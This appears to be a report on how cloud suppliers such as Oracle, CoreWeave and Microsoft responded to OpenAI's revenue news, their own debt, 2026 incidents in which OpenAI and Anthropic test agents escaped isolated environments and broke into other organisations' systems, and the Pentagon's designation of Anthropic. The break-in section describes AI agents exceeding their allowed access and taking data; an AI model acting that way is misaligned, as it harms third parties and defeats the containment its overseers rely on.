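In late September the press reported that OpenAI's annual revenue was running at about $68 billion. On 8 October investors learned that OpenAI itself had put the figure at about $50 billion. The higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, according to UA.News' *Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave shares fall after OpenAI revenue data*, which relays a CNBC report.

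OpenAI had not lost any sales between the two reports, and it told investors that this measure of revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter. But a supplier that had been counting on a customer with $68 billion a year would have had reason to reconsider how easily that customer could pay.

At 1:45 that afternoon, CoreWeave was down 7% and Oracle 5%, while a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 was down 1% (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*). Relative to the fund, CoreWeave had fallen 6 percentage points and Oracle 4. Oracle ended the day almost 6% lower, according to the German article *Oracle-Aktie -6%* (2026).

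Moadel attributes the falls to borrowing costs. CoreWeave pays interest now, while its contracts bring in revenue over several years, so higher interest rates hurt it even if every customer pays. Nebius, another specialised provider, fell 6%, though it is better known for its contracts with Microsoft and Meta than for any work for OpenAI. A fund of cloud companies fell only 0.9%. Investors' worry about debt would explain this pattern at least as well as worry about OpenAI.

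The two explanations are hard to separate because an indebted supplier needs its customer to pay on time, and a lender that doubts the customer's ability to pay will charge the supplier more to borrow.

### 14 October: CoreWeave's bonds

Five days later, bad news emerged about a supplier, CoreWeave. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart showing that the yield on $1.25 billion of its bonds had briefly passed 15%. A bond pays fixed interest, so its yield rises when its price falls. A yield of 15% suggests that investors see a serious risk of not being repaid. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with CoreWeave in renting out computing power, replied "Yikes".

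CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the next day and Oracle's fell 8.8%, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026). Even if the market had fallen 3% that day, CoreWeave would have fallen 12.5 percentage points more than the market, and Oracle 5.8 points more. Shares in three smaller data-centre companies each fell more than 10%, and shares in Dell, which sells servers to several neoclouds, fell about 11%.

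Oracle fell more than twice as far on news about CoreWeave's bonds as it had in April on news about its own largest customer. Investors apparently treated companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres as a group, much as investors once treated chemical companies after an accident at one of them.

CoreWeave had about $50 billion of outstanding obligations. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, "more than supports" its debts. The backlog was $104 billion in June, but CoreWeave has to pay for electricity, buildings and chips out of that revenue, and it receives the money only if its customers can pay. The high yield on its bonds does not raise the interest on those it has already sold, but it indicates what new borrowing might cost. At 15%, interest on another $10 billion would be $1.5 billion a year.

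### 4 December: growth stalls

The largest fall in suppliers' share prices linked to OpenAI's revenue came in December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about 20% below its target for the quarter. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, growth had stalled since the end of September, partly because of a sluggish debut for the GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI replied that its revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, but the reported slowdown came after that quarter.

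CoreWeave's shares fell 12% (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). Oracle closed 9.4% lower at $97.52. The Nasdaq composite fell 2.4%, so CoreWeave fell 9.6 percentage points more than the index and Oracle 7.0 points more.

La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026) provides the index figures needed to try the remedy that Johannesson and colleagues recommend. Subtracting the S&P 500's 1.5% fall leaves 7.9 percentage points of Oracle's loss. Subtracting the 0.2% fall in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies with much less weight in AI, leaves 9.2. The two estimates differ by 1.3 points, but Oracle's loss is large on either benchmark.

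Nvidia's shares fell almost 8% that day after reports that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Regulators were already examining possible accounting problems at the company. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* attributes the fall in technology shares to OpenAI's revenue, whereas La Nación identifies Nvidia as the biggest drag on the market. Doubts about Nvidia alone could have lowered Oracle's and CoreWeave's share prices, since both companies depend on its chips and on investors' enthusiasm for AI.

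Anthropic's shares rose 4% the same day. If investors had concluded that demand for AI was collapsing, they would probably have sold Anthropic too. They may have thought that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic. In that case, total demand for chips might hold up, and Oracle's problem would be that it had relied on the wrong developer.

| Date in 2026 | News | Oracle | CoreWeave | Market | Oracle minus market | CoreWeave minus market |
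|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | OpenAI missed revenue and user targets | −4.0% | −5.8% | −0.9% | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| 8 October (early afternoon) | Lower figure for OpenAI's revenue | −5% | −7% | −1% | −4 | −6 |
| 14 October | CoreWeave's bond yields | −8.8% | −15.5% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4 December | OpenAI's growth stalled | −9.4% | −12% | −2.4% | −7.0 | −9.6 |

### How much the falls prove

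A proper event study would also test whether falls of this size are unusual for these shares. Suppose, for illustration, that CoreWeave's abnormal returns on ordinary days follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A loss of at least 4.9 points would then occur by chance on about one day in nine, so the April fall would be unremarkable, but a loss of at least 9.6 points would occur on fewer than one day in a hundred.

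The sample is also biased. Journalists write about OpenAI's effect on its suppliers on days when the suppliers' shares fall, and bad news that investors ignored is much easier to overlook. A fairer test would list every report on OpenAI's finances before looking at any share prices. It would also include good news, such as the $300 billion contract that sent Oracle's shares up sharply in September 2025.

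Looking only at one-day falls also misses slower losses. Oracle's shares fell about 29% between the afternoon of 8 October and the close on 4 December, but only a little over half of that came from the falls on 14 October and 4 December. The whole market was weak during this period. By 27 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, amid worries about the cost of AI and how companies were borrowing to pay for it, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

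### Dependence on OpenAI

In the recall study, suppliers with more revenue at stake lost more. The cloud companies do not say how much of their backlog comes from each customer, but outsiders have estimated it. The figures below, in billions of dollars as of 30 October 2026, come from a chart that a market commentator, Oguz Erkan, shared on X, as reported in the German article *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026).

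| Provider | Total backlog | Owed by OpenAI | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 664 | 340 | 51% | None shown |
| Microsoft | 677 | 280 | 41% | 4% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 578 | 165 | 29% | 17% |
| Google Cloud | 561 | None | None | 36% |

A chart on social media is a weak source, but the credit rating agency S&P had also estimated in July that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog. The companies themselves reported the totals.

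Dependence on OpenAI can explain why Oracle's shares fall after bad news about OpenAI. It does not explain why Microsoft's shares rose in April, when Microsoft also had a very large contract with OpenAI, or why CoreWeave's shares fell further than Oracle's each time. CoreWeave probably depends on OpenAI less than Oracle does. Its backlog also includes large contracts with Microsoft and Meta, and the $11.9 billion OpenAI contract that Global News mentions equals only about a ninth of that backlog, though CoreWeave has signed other contracts with OpenAI.

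### Debt

Differences in debt fit the pattern in share prices better. Microsoft can pay for much of its construction with profits from its other businesses, while Oracle and CoreWeave have had to borrow so much that they could struggle if a customer paid late.

Warnings about Oracle go back at least to October 2025, when KeyBanc Capital Markets calculated that it might need to borrow about $100 billion to fulfil its OpenAI contract. Techzine's *Cloud costs put pressure on Oracle shares* reports that rating agencies were already warning that OpenAI might fail to pay. According to Semafor's *Oracle stocks drop amid AI bubble fears* (2025), Oracle's shares fell 11% that December after it reported higher spending on data centres and lower sales than investors expected. So investors had doubts about Oracle's borrowing well before OpenAI missed its targets.

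Oracle ended its 2026 financial year with $167 billion of debt and lease obligations and $31.9 billion in cash and similar assets, according to *Oracle-Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026), another article on the German site that published the backlog estimates. It had also signed data-centre leases worth a further $288 billion that had not yet begun. Unless those leases have unusual exit terms, Oracle will owe the rent whether or not OpenAI pays.

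S&P rates Oracle BBB−, one step above junk. A downgrade would force some funds to sell their Oracle bonds, because they aren't allowed to hold junk bonds. Oracle already pays interest of up to 8.65% on some of its bonds.

The price of insuring against an Oracle default has also risen, with the fee for five years of cover reaching a record in November. Investors buy this protection through credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Buyers do not necessarily expect a default, since a bank that has lent to Oracle may want to reduce its exposure.

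Thin margins make the debt riskier. Internal documents showed that Oracle took in about $900 million from renting out servers with Nvidia chips in the quarter to August 2025, and made a gross profit of about $125 million. That is roughly 14 cents on the dollar, before interest. If Oracle had to cut its prices by 14% to keep OpenAI or attract someone else, and its costs stayed the same, the gross profit would disappear. (Margins may improve as new data centres fill up, so one early quarter may be unrepresentative.)

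A supplier can lose money long before its customer misses a payment. In November Oracle sold $10 billion of new shares at $116 each. To raise the same amount at the closing price on 4 December, it would have had to sell about 19% more shares, which would have left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

### Whether someone else would take the space

A supplier's loss from an unpaid contract depends heavily on how quickly it can find another tenant. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, is a small example. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion there, and Meta held talks about taking the space.

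Meta's interest suggests that a good site with access to power can attract another large customer when computing capacity is scarce. But Meta's talks don't guarantee a lease, and an unfinished expansion is easier to adapt than a hall full of chips chosen for OpenAI. Oracle also had only one project to fill, whereas if OpenAI collapsed, all its suppliers would be looking for tenants at once.

According to the estimates in Erkan's chart, OpenAI owes Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a total of about $785 billion. Erkan argues that if OpenAI failed, Anthropic would have to take over the capacity reserved for OpenAI. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had passed $900 billion by 10 November, so taking over OpenAI's as well would almost double them. Anthropic might want some of the best sites at a discount, but it is hard to see how it could pay for all of them.

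Oracle would be much better off if OpenAI gradually lost ground to Anthropic than if both developers ran short of money at the same time. Anthropic's rise on 4 December suggests that investors thought the gradual outcome more likely, at least on that day.

### Did suppliers or lenders pull back?

None of the press reports on these falls describes a supplier withdrawing capacity from OpenAI. Oracle, the most exposed of the large suppliers, raised more money to keep building. In November it completed a plan to raise $20 billion, half from new shares and half from notes, on top of $20 billion from share sales earlier in the financial year. It then told Reuters that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfil our contract with OpenAI" (quoted in ABC Money, *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, 2026).

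Investors still provided the money, but within days Oracle's shares were trading almost 13% below the $116 that buyers of the new shares had paid. Oracle may have enough money to build what it promised OpenAI, but its announcement did not show that OpenAI will have enough to rent it.

Oracle has also arranged to carry less of the cost itself. It plans to invest $90–95 billion in its 2027 financial year and expects customers to pay back up to $25 billion of that. A supplier that feared unpaid bills would want this sort of protection, but Oracle might have asked for it just to borrow less.

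Most of the visible pullback came from OpenAI and its investors. Some OpenAI executives had said the company needed $1.5 trillion of computing infrastructure, but by April 2026 it was citing about $600 billion. Hindustan Times reported that many of the computing deals OpenAI announced in late 2025 "failed to materialize as originally planned". Suppliers might have been cautious in private negotiations, or OpenAI might simply have realised that it could not afford the larger plan.

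By early December OpenAI had lowered its target for a new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's suppliers depend on its investors, because its revenue does not yet cover its spending commitments. If those investors stopped funding OpenAI, Oracle could fully meet its contract and still not be paid.

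## Suppliers' response to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. The break-ins are the closest available test of whether cloud companies fear blame for a developer's safety failures, because the press covered them heavily and both developers' suppliers have large businesses to protect. No supplier publicly suspended either developer or announced new safety conditions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned companies not to trust AI models, but Microsoft kept selling them.

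### The incidents

From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside an isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The National. OpenAI disclosed this the following week. It later said the agents had got into four accounts at four services, which it did not name, according to Quartz (2026). One of the four was Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing power for AI.

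On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during security tests. On 23 September Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, linked OpenAI's agents to attacks on an Australian government health website and a free data service. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the agents took unpublished statistics from the Australian site but no patient data. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and shelved a planned release.

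### What suppliers said and did

| Date in 2026 | Supplier | Statement or action |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Modal | Denied that the agents had compromised its platform |
| 29 July | Microsoft | Told investors that the Hugging Face attack showed the danger of depending on one model |
| 30 July | Amazon | Said its spending would reach $220 billion this year |
| 27 August | Microsoft, AWS, Google, Oracle | Signed a letter on cyber defence with OpenAI and Anthropic |
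| 14 September | Microsoft | Published limits on how it develops its own most advanced models |
| 10 October | Microsoft | Told companies to assume that an AI model is compromised |
| November | Oracle | Finished raising $20 billion and said it could fund its whole OpenAI contract |

Searches of company statements, earnings calls and business news found no supplier that suspended OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins, changed a contract because of them, or made further service depend on safety tests. They also found no public comment on the break-ins from CoreWeave or SpaceX.

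Amazon's and Oracle's spending is weak evidence that they were unconcerned. Amazon's $220 billion pays for capacity that many customers will use, and Oracle had promised OpenAI its data centres long before July. A company that became worried about OpenAI's agents might still finish buildings it had already started.

The searches found no public reaction from a supplier to OpenAI's September pause either. A supplier that wanted OpenAI to pause training had no need to demand it once OpenAI had done so. The pause may also have cost suppliers very little. If OpenAI's contracts guarantee minimum payments, as Anthropic's do, its suppliers would have been paid even while some of the chips sat idle.

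### Microsoft's advice to its customers

Of the suppliers, Microsoft said the most about the break-ins. On its earnings call of 29 July (Microsoft, 2026), an analyst asked how the company would benefit if customers moved to open or custom models, given its own large exposure to frontier developers. Nadella brought up the Hugging Face incident without being asked about it, and said the main lesson was that "you can't depend on any one model". He said a company might need several models to repair the damage that one had caused, and should not be stuck if one of them refused to help.

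Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud just hit a new milestone*, points out that this was a striking comment from OpenAI's former exclusive cloud provider. But Nadella did not call OpenAI careless or say that Microsoft would ask it for anything. tbreak's *Microsoft is done pretending it isn’t competing with its own AI partners* calls the remark "less about safety than about supply" and describes it as a product pitch. Microsoft sells access to more than 11,000 models, including its own, so it can profit when a customer decides to use OpenAI for only part of its work. That week it had also introduced a security system in which teams of AI agents simulate attacks and fix weaknesses, and news of rogue agents could help sell that system.

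Nadella had started warning customers about AI developers before OpenAI admitted its role. On 16 July, Fortune (2026) reported his claim that the developers were taking know-how from their business customers. Companies also had other reasons to buy from several developers, since the US government had recently blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models. The number of Microsoft customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Nadella would probably have recommended using several models in July even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

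On 10 October, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wrote on X that "we must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," as quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. He wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, tamper-proof records of what agents do, independent audits, and public disclosure of major failures. He also told companies not to rely on model makers' assurances, although Microsoft is a major shareholder in one of those makers.

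According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, Nadella compared models to employees who have access to important systems and might make mistakes or be compromised. Most of his proposals would change how companies deploy models. None of the proposals that NDTV and Financial Express describe would have a cloud company withhold computing power from a developer that failed a safety test. Microsoft's tenets of 14 September applied to the models it develops itself, so they put no new conditions on OpenAI as a customer.

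Nadella's post could still protect Microsoft's reputation. If a model that Microsoft resells damages a bank's systems, Microsoft can reply that it told everyone to contain such models and offered the tools to do it. The bank, rather than Microsoft, might then look careless. A warning like this costs almost nothing, and unlike a suspension, it doesn't endanger OpenAI's payments to Microsoft or the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

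Microsoft's comments are consistent with some fear of reputational spillover, but they fit a sales campaign just as well. Its behaviour would be better evidence of its motive. A company that feared blame would probably restrict the riskiest agents on its platform even when customers wanted them, while one that mainly wanted sales would offer the agents and charge for the safeguards.

### The August letter

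On 27 August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published an open letter warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become much more common within months. Microsoft, AWS, Google and Oracle signed it, as did Anthropic and more than a hundred other organisations. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*, reports that the letter makes requests of four groups:

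- organisations in general, which should fix serious weaknesses and hold AI-generated code to higher standards
- security and technology vendors, which should test their products against current models and share what they learn about threats
- governments, which should coordinate and pay to protect essential services
- frontier AI developers, which should give defenders access to models, fund them, help during attacks and be accountable for their own systems.

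The letter gives developers the longest list, but it contains no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets, so a cloud company could sign it without changing how it treats OpenAI. By contrast, even the chemical industry's Responsible Care program gave companies safety codes to follow.

The four cloud companies signed a document alongside OpenAI about the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated, although a supplier afraid of being linked to OpenAI could have declined. The four companies may have thought that joint action would reassure the public, or that a company missing from such a long list would look indifferent to security.

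The other signatories may be more revealing, as they included Citigroup, Capital One, Visa and Mastercard, the sort of security-conscious customers that a cloud company would not want to lose. If these companies were willing to appear alongside OpenAI so soon after the break-in, they were unlikely to leave Microsoft for renting computers to OpenAI.

### Who took the blame

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed any sign of a breach of customers' Azure or AWS environments. OpenAI left some of the affected services unnamed, so its disclosure did not rule out every cloud company. But the obvious culprit in each case was the developer that had built the agents and failed to contain them.

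Of the compute providers, Modal came closest to being blamed. Fortune's first report on its involvement said the agents had "breached a second technology company". Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the fault lay in code a customer was running and that Modal's own systems had no flaw. He said the same in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Hugging Face then changed its account of the attack to say that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way", according to another Fortune report (2026).

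Modal evidently cared a lot about distinguishing a breach of its platform from a breach of one customer's account. In Wang and Laufer's terms, a vulnerability in the platform would be a sign of a wider problem, unlike one customer's badly secured code.

The correction only partly worked. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) correctly identifies the victim as a customer and adds that Modal's core platform was not breached. But after Anthropic's disclosure, The National still said that Modal itself was "reported to have been hacked". It is unknown whether Modal lost any business over this. Modal is a private company, so it has no share price to check.

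Modal's case is less relevant here because nobody suggested that it should have refused to serve OpenAI, since the agents had used another customer's account. Modal was defending the security of its product, as a cloud company would after any hack, whether or not AI was involved.

Other suppliers drew attention for their own products. OpenAI said that its agents had reached the internet by exploiting software made by JFrog, a company that sells tools to programmers. Meta blamed Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, for an incident of its own. JFrog and Irregular were much more directly involved than a company that only rents out chips would be, since JFrog made the software that failed and Irregular was responsible for testing. An incident can also reflect well on a supplier. Deutscher reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, blocked two of the attempts on the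 Australian site.

Legal responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. Imran Zualkernan, a computer scientist at the American University of Sharjah, told The National that people generally bear less responsibility if they lacked knowledge and control, among other conditions. A company that only rents out chips could argue this more easily than one that resells the model. Gerald Beuchelt, head of information security at the software company Acronis, said nobody had yet ruled on whether EU law requires the developer or the victim to report such an incident. He did not mention the developer's cloud provider.

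In October, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also aimed its warning at developers, telling companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. A supplier could reasonably conclude that officials would pursue Anthropic or OpenAI first.

### Share prices after the disclosures

The available figures do not show the suppliers' shares falling more than the market when news of the break-ins came out. The shares should have done so if investors had expected the break-ins to drive away many cloud customers, but much bigger news was also moving them on those days.

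On 22 July, in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, the S&P 500 fell 0.14% and the Nasdaq composite 0.57%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street indices dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus*. Investors were waiting for Alphabet's and Tesla's results and worrying about oil prices. Any alarm about AI agents had little visible effect on the indexes.

Amazon's shares fell about 7% between 10 and 24 July, from $250.13 to a four-week low of $232.01, based on figures in Trading Economics' *Amazon Stock Price Hits 4-week Low* (2026). Alphabet and Tesla reported negative cash flow in the week Amazon reached that low, which set off a wave of selling in AI-related shares, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply higher, lifted by soaring Microsoft*. Amazon had also lagged the market all year because investors disliked how much it was spending on AI. The timing of the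 fall is therefore weak evidence of a reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

Quarterly results then affected share prices far more than anything else did. The table shows each share's return minus the S&P 500's, as in the rough calculations for OpenAI's financial news.

| Date in 2026 | Share | Change | S&P 500 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Microsoft, after its results | +15.5% | +1.7% | +13.8 |
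| 30 July | Amazon, before its results | +3.9% | +1.7% | +2.2 |
| 31 July | Amazon, after its results | +15.3% | +0.7% | +14.6 |

Microsoft's share price rise was its largest in nearly 18 years. *Microsoft's best day since 2008 leads stocks* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) attributes it to higher profits, strong cloud growth and relief that Microsoft had not announced a big increase in AI spending. Amazon's jump came the day after Anthropic's disclosure, but Fortune (2026) reported it amid a busy week of company results, so investors in both companies had more than the news about rogue agents to react to.

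Rises this large could easily obscure a modest loss from the break-ins. In the recall study, suppliers lost an average of 0.4% on the day of the carmaker's announcement. For Microsoft, worth about $2.9 trillion before its shares jumped, that would be roughly $12 billion. Its market value rose by about $450 billion on 30 July, so a loss of that size would have reduced the day's gain by less than 3%.

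Microsoft's investors seem to have worried more that OpenAI might not pay its bills than that its agents would embarrass Microsoft. Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft’s stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008*, says that a new disclosure about OpenAI offered them "some respite". On the earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood had said that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies. This would reassure investors worried about unpaid bills but do little for those worried about a scandal, which would put the business from those other customers at risk.

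The September figures are even less informative. Microsoft's shares were trading at $495.66 on 17 September, according to Google Finance, before OpenAI's pause. They closed at $508.96 on 29 September, the day after the press reported the shelved release, and at $529.76 on 7 October. Without the market's return over the same period, this rise of nearly 7% in three weeks is not evidence that Microsoft did unusually well.

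Oracle's share price is also a poor measure of how investors reacted to OpenAI's pause. On 24 September Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events beyond a company's control excuse it from a contractual duty. Any movement in its shares over the following days could be a response to the notice, the pause or both.

Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An 'Insider Risk'* reports that Microsoft's shares also rose more than 2% on Friday 9 October. The federal task force issued its warning late that day and Nadella published his the next day, so the rise cannot show how investors reacted to either.

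### What a flat share price would miss

A supplier could suffer real reputational harm without any visible fall in its shares, even on a quiet day. Microsoft's cloud took in $214 billion in the year to June, about $190 billion of it from customers other than frontier developers. If the break-ins eventually cost Microsoft 1% of that $190 billion, the loss would be roughly $1.9 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the whole company's revenue. If profits and share value fell in proportion, the drop would be no bigger than the shares' movement on many ordinary days.

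Customers also leave slowly. A hospital that lost confidence in Azure in July might not move until its contract expired, and investors could easily fail to predict the move. Customers who trusted Microsoft less but stayed would not affect its share price.

Gains can also cancel out losses. If the break-ins frightened some customers away from AI agents and persuaded others to buy Microsoft's security products, its shares might not move even though its reputation had suffered. A survey of cloud customers before and after the incidents, or a count of contracts they declined to renew, would be much better evidence of reputational harm than share prices.

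### Why no supplier left

One explanation is that suppliers were not very worried. The public blamed OpenAI and Anthropic, no large cloud company's platform was known to have failed, and rival clouds served the same developers. Suppliers may have thought that *s* in the earlier formula, the share of their other business they would lose, was close to zero for an incident of this size.

Microsoft's figures suggest how large *s* would have to be before leaving made sense. Frontier model companies accounted for a little over a tenth of its cloud revenue, or at least $21 billion. Microsoft would have to lose about 11% of its other cloud revenue to lose the same amount. The real threshold is higher, since other customers also buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Azure. No reported incident came close to driving away that many customers.

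Suppliers may instead have been too committed to leave. In the financial year that ended in June, Microsoft recorded gains of nearly $5 billion on its investment in OpenAI and $3.2 billion on its investment in Anthropic. A public break with either developer could have reversed some of those gains and might have breached a contract worth far more. Ashish Nadkarni, an analyst at the research company IDC, told The National that no major company seemed to want to leave the AI spending race, partly because of how it would look. If he is right, concern for reputation could encourage cloud companies to keep serving AI developers.

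The shortage of computing power makes this explanation less convincing. Microsoft told investors that demand still exceeded its available capacity, and Hood described its infrastructure as "pretty fungible", meaning it can serve many kinds of customer. If OpenAI had left, Microsoft could probably have rented much of that capacity to others.

Suppliers may also have acted in private. Microsoft and Amazon could have asked OpenAI for details of the attack, insisted on stronger isolation for future tests, or threatened to delay new capacity. As shareholders, they had good reason to keep any such demands quiet. Nothing public suggests that a supplier influenced OpenAI's decision to pause training, but the companies probably wouldn't announce it if one had.

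Anthropic's stock market filing is some evidence that its suppliers took no private action, because the terms it discloses mostly cover payment and exit. However, a filing can leave out operational conditions that investors would not consider important. For OpenAI, the best evidence would be contract amendments or emails with its suppliers from late July and September.

The first explanation fits the public evidence best, but only for incidents like these, in which the agents took some data and gained access they should not have had, and the damage stayed outside the big cloud platforms. It would face a much harder test if an agent that a business bought through Amazon or Microsoft destroyed the records of other customers on the same cloud. Those customers would have a direct reason to blame their provider, which could not use Modal's defense of pointing to one customer's code.

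## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

On 27 February 2026, more than four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell cloud services to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). If Hegseth could enforce the ban, each of them would have to stop doing business with either the Pentagon or Anthropic. The dispute was about two limits that Anthropic put on the military's use of Claude, and nobody had accused Claude of causing an accident.

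### The failed contract talks

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

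In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a vendor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

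On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the ban on contractors. A few hours later OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified military systems.

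### What Hegseth announced and what the law covered

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its systems. The Pentagon used two statutes:

- 10 U.S.C. § 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.
- 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), concerns the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

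Both concern what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. Hegseth's announcement also covered business unrelated to the military. The formal notices, which Anthropic received on 4 March, were much narrower. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports Amodei's view that they applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. The table compares the announcement with the notices as Anthropic and Microsoft read them.

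| A cloud company's business | Announcement of 27 February | Notices of 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| Renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic | Barred | Allowed |
| Selling Claude to a hospital or bank | Barred | Allowed |
| Supplying Claude under a Pentagon contract | Barred | Barred |
| Using Claude for internal work loosely connected to a Pentagon contract | Barred | Unclear |

The difference between the announced ban and the notices was worth a lot to suppliers. The diversified provider in the earlier example gains $20 billion from serving a developer. If its Pentagon business is worth $40 billion, it would drop the developer under the announced ban to avoid losing that business. Under the notices, it can keep both customers by removing the developer's model from its defence products. If that costs $1 billion, the provider is $19 billion better off than if it had dropped the developer.

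### How the three suppliers responded

On 5 and 6 March, spokespeople for Microsoft, Google and Amazon told CNBC that Claude would stay available outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Microsoft would keep offering Claude in its office software, GitHub (its platform for programmers) and Foundry (its marketplace for AI models) to everyone except the Pentagon. Google kept it on Vertex AI, and Amazon kept it on Bedrock and on GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for government work. Amazon therefore seems to have excluded defence customers rather than all government customers.

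Before any court had ruled on the designation, Microsoft relied on its own lawyers' conclusion that the company could continue to work with Anthropic on "non-defense related projects".

Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles, gave in more readily. It promised to follow the government's direction and look for other models, and expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single vendor. Lockheed had far more to lose by annoying the Pentagon than by dropping Claude. By contrast, Anthropic was a very large customer of Microsoft, Google and Amazon as well as a vendor.

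Microsoft's exclusion of the Pentagon is the clearest case of a supplier withdrawing Claude from defence customers. None of these accounts covers which models the three cloud companies offered in place of Claude, though some other contractors told their employees to switch to alternatives such as OpenAI's models.

The accounts also do not describe any supplier selling its Anthropic shares or cancelling an investment. Anthropic's minimum payments to all three companies begin after the designation. The companies may have negotiated some of these terms earlier, but the Pentagon's hostility evidently did not stop the deals.

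Dropping Anthropic might also have annoyed other customers. Anthropic said more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after Hegseth's announcement. O'Brien and Toropin attribute the surge to people who sided with Anthropic's moral stance.

### What suppliers did in court

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation in the federal district court in San Francisco and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The next day, Microsoft (2026) asked the San Francisco court to suspend the designation for existing contracts.

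Microsoft complained mainly about cost and confusion. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, but contractors had to comply immediately. They would have to find every product that contained Claude, rebuild it and perhaps renegotiate the contract. Microsoft also didn't know whether it could use Claude for work incidental to a Pentagon contract, or how other agencies would interpret the designation. Microsoft largely took Anthropic's side in the original dispute, saying that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control.

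Microsoft came unusually close to saying that suppliers fear damage to their other business. It argued that continuing to work with Anthropic, "even where permissible", would bring new risks and costs to its public-sector and commercial operations because the government had labelled Anthropic a threat to national security. It added that companies would "change the way they approach" their business relationships if the government could disrupt a product by designating one component.

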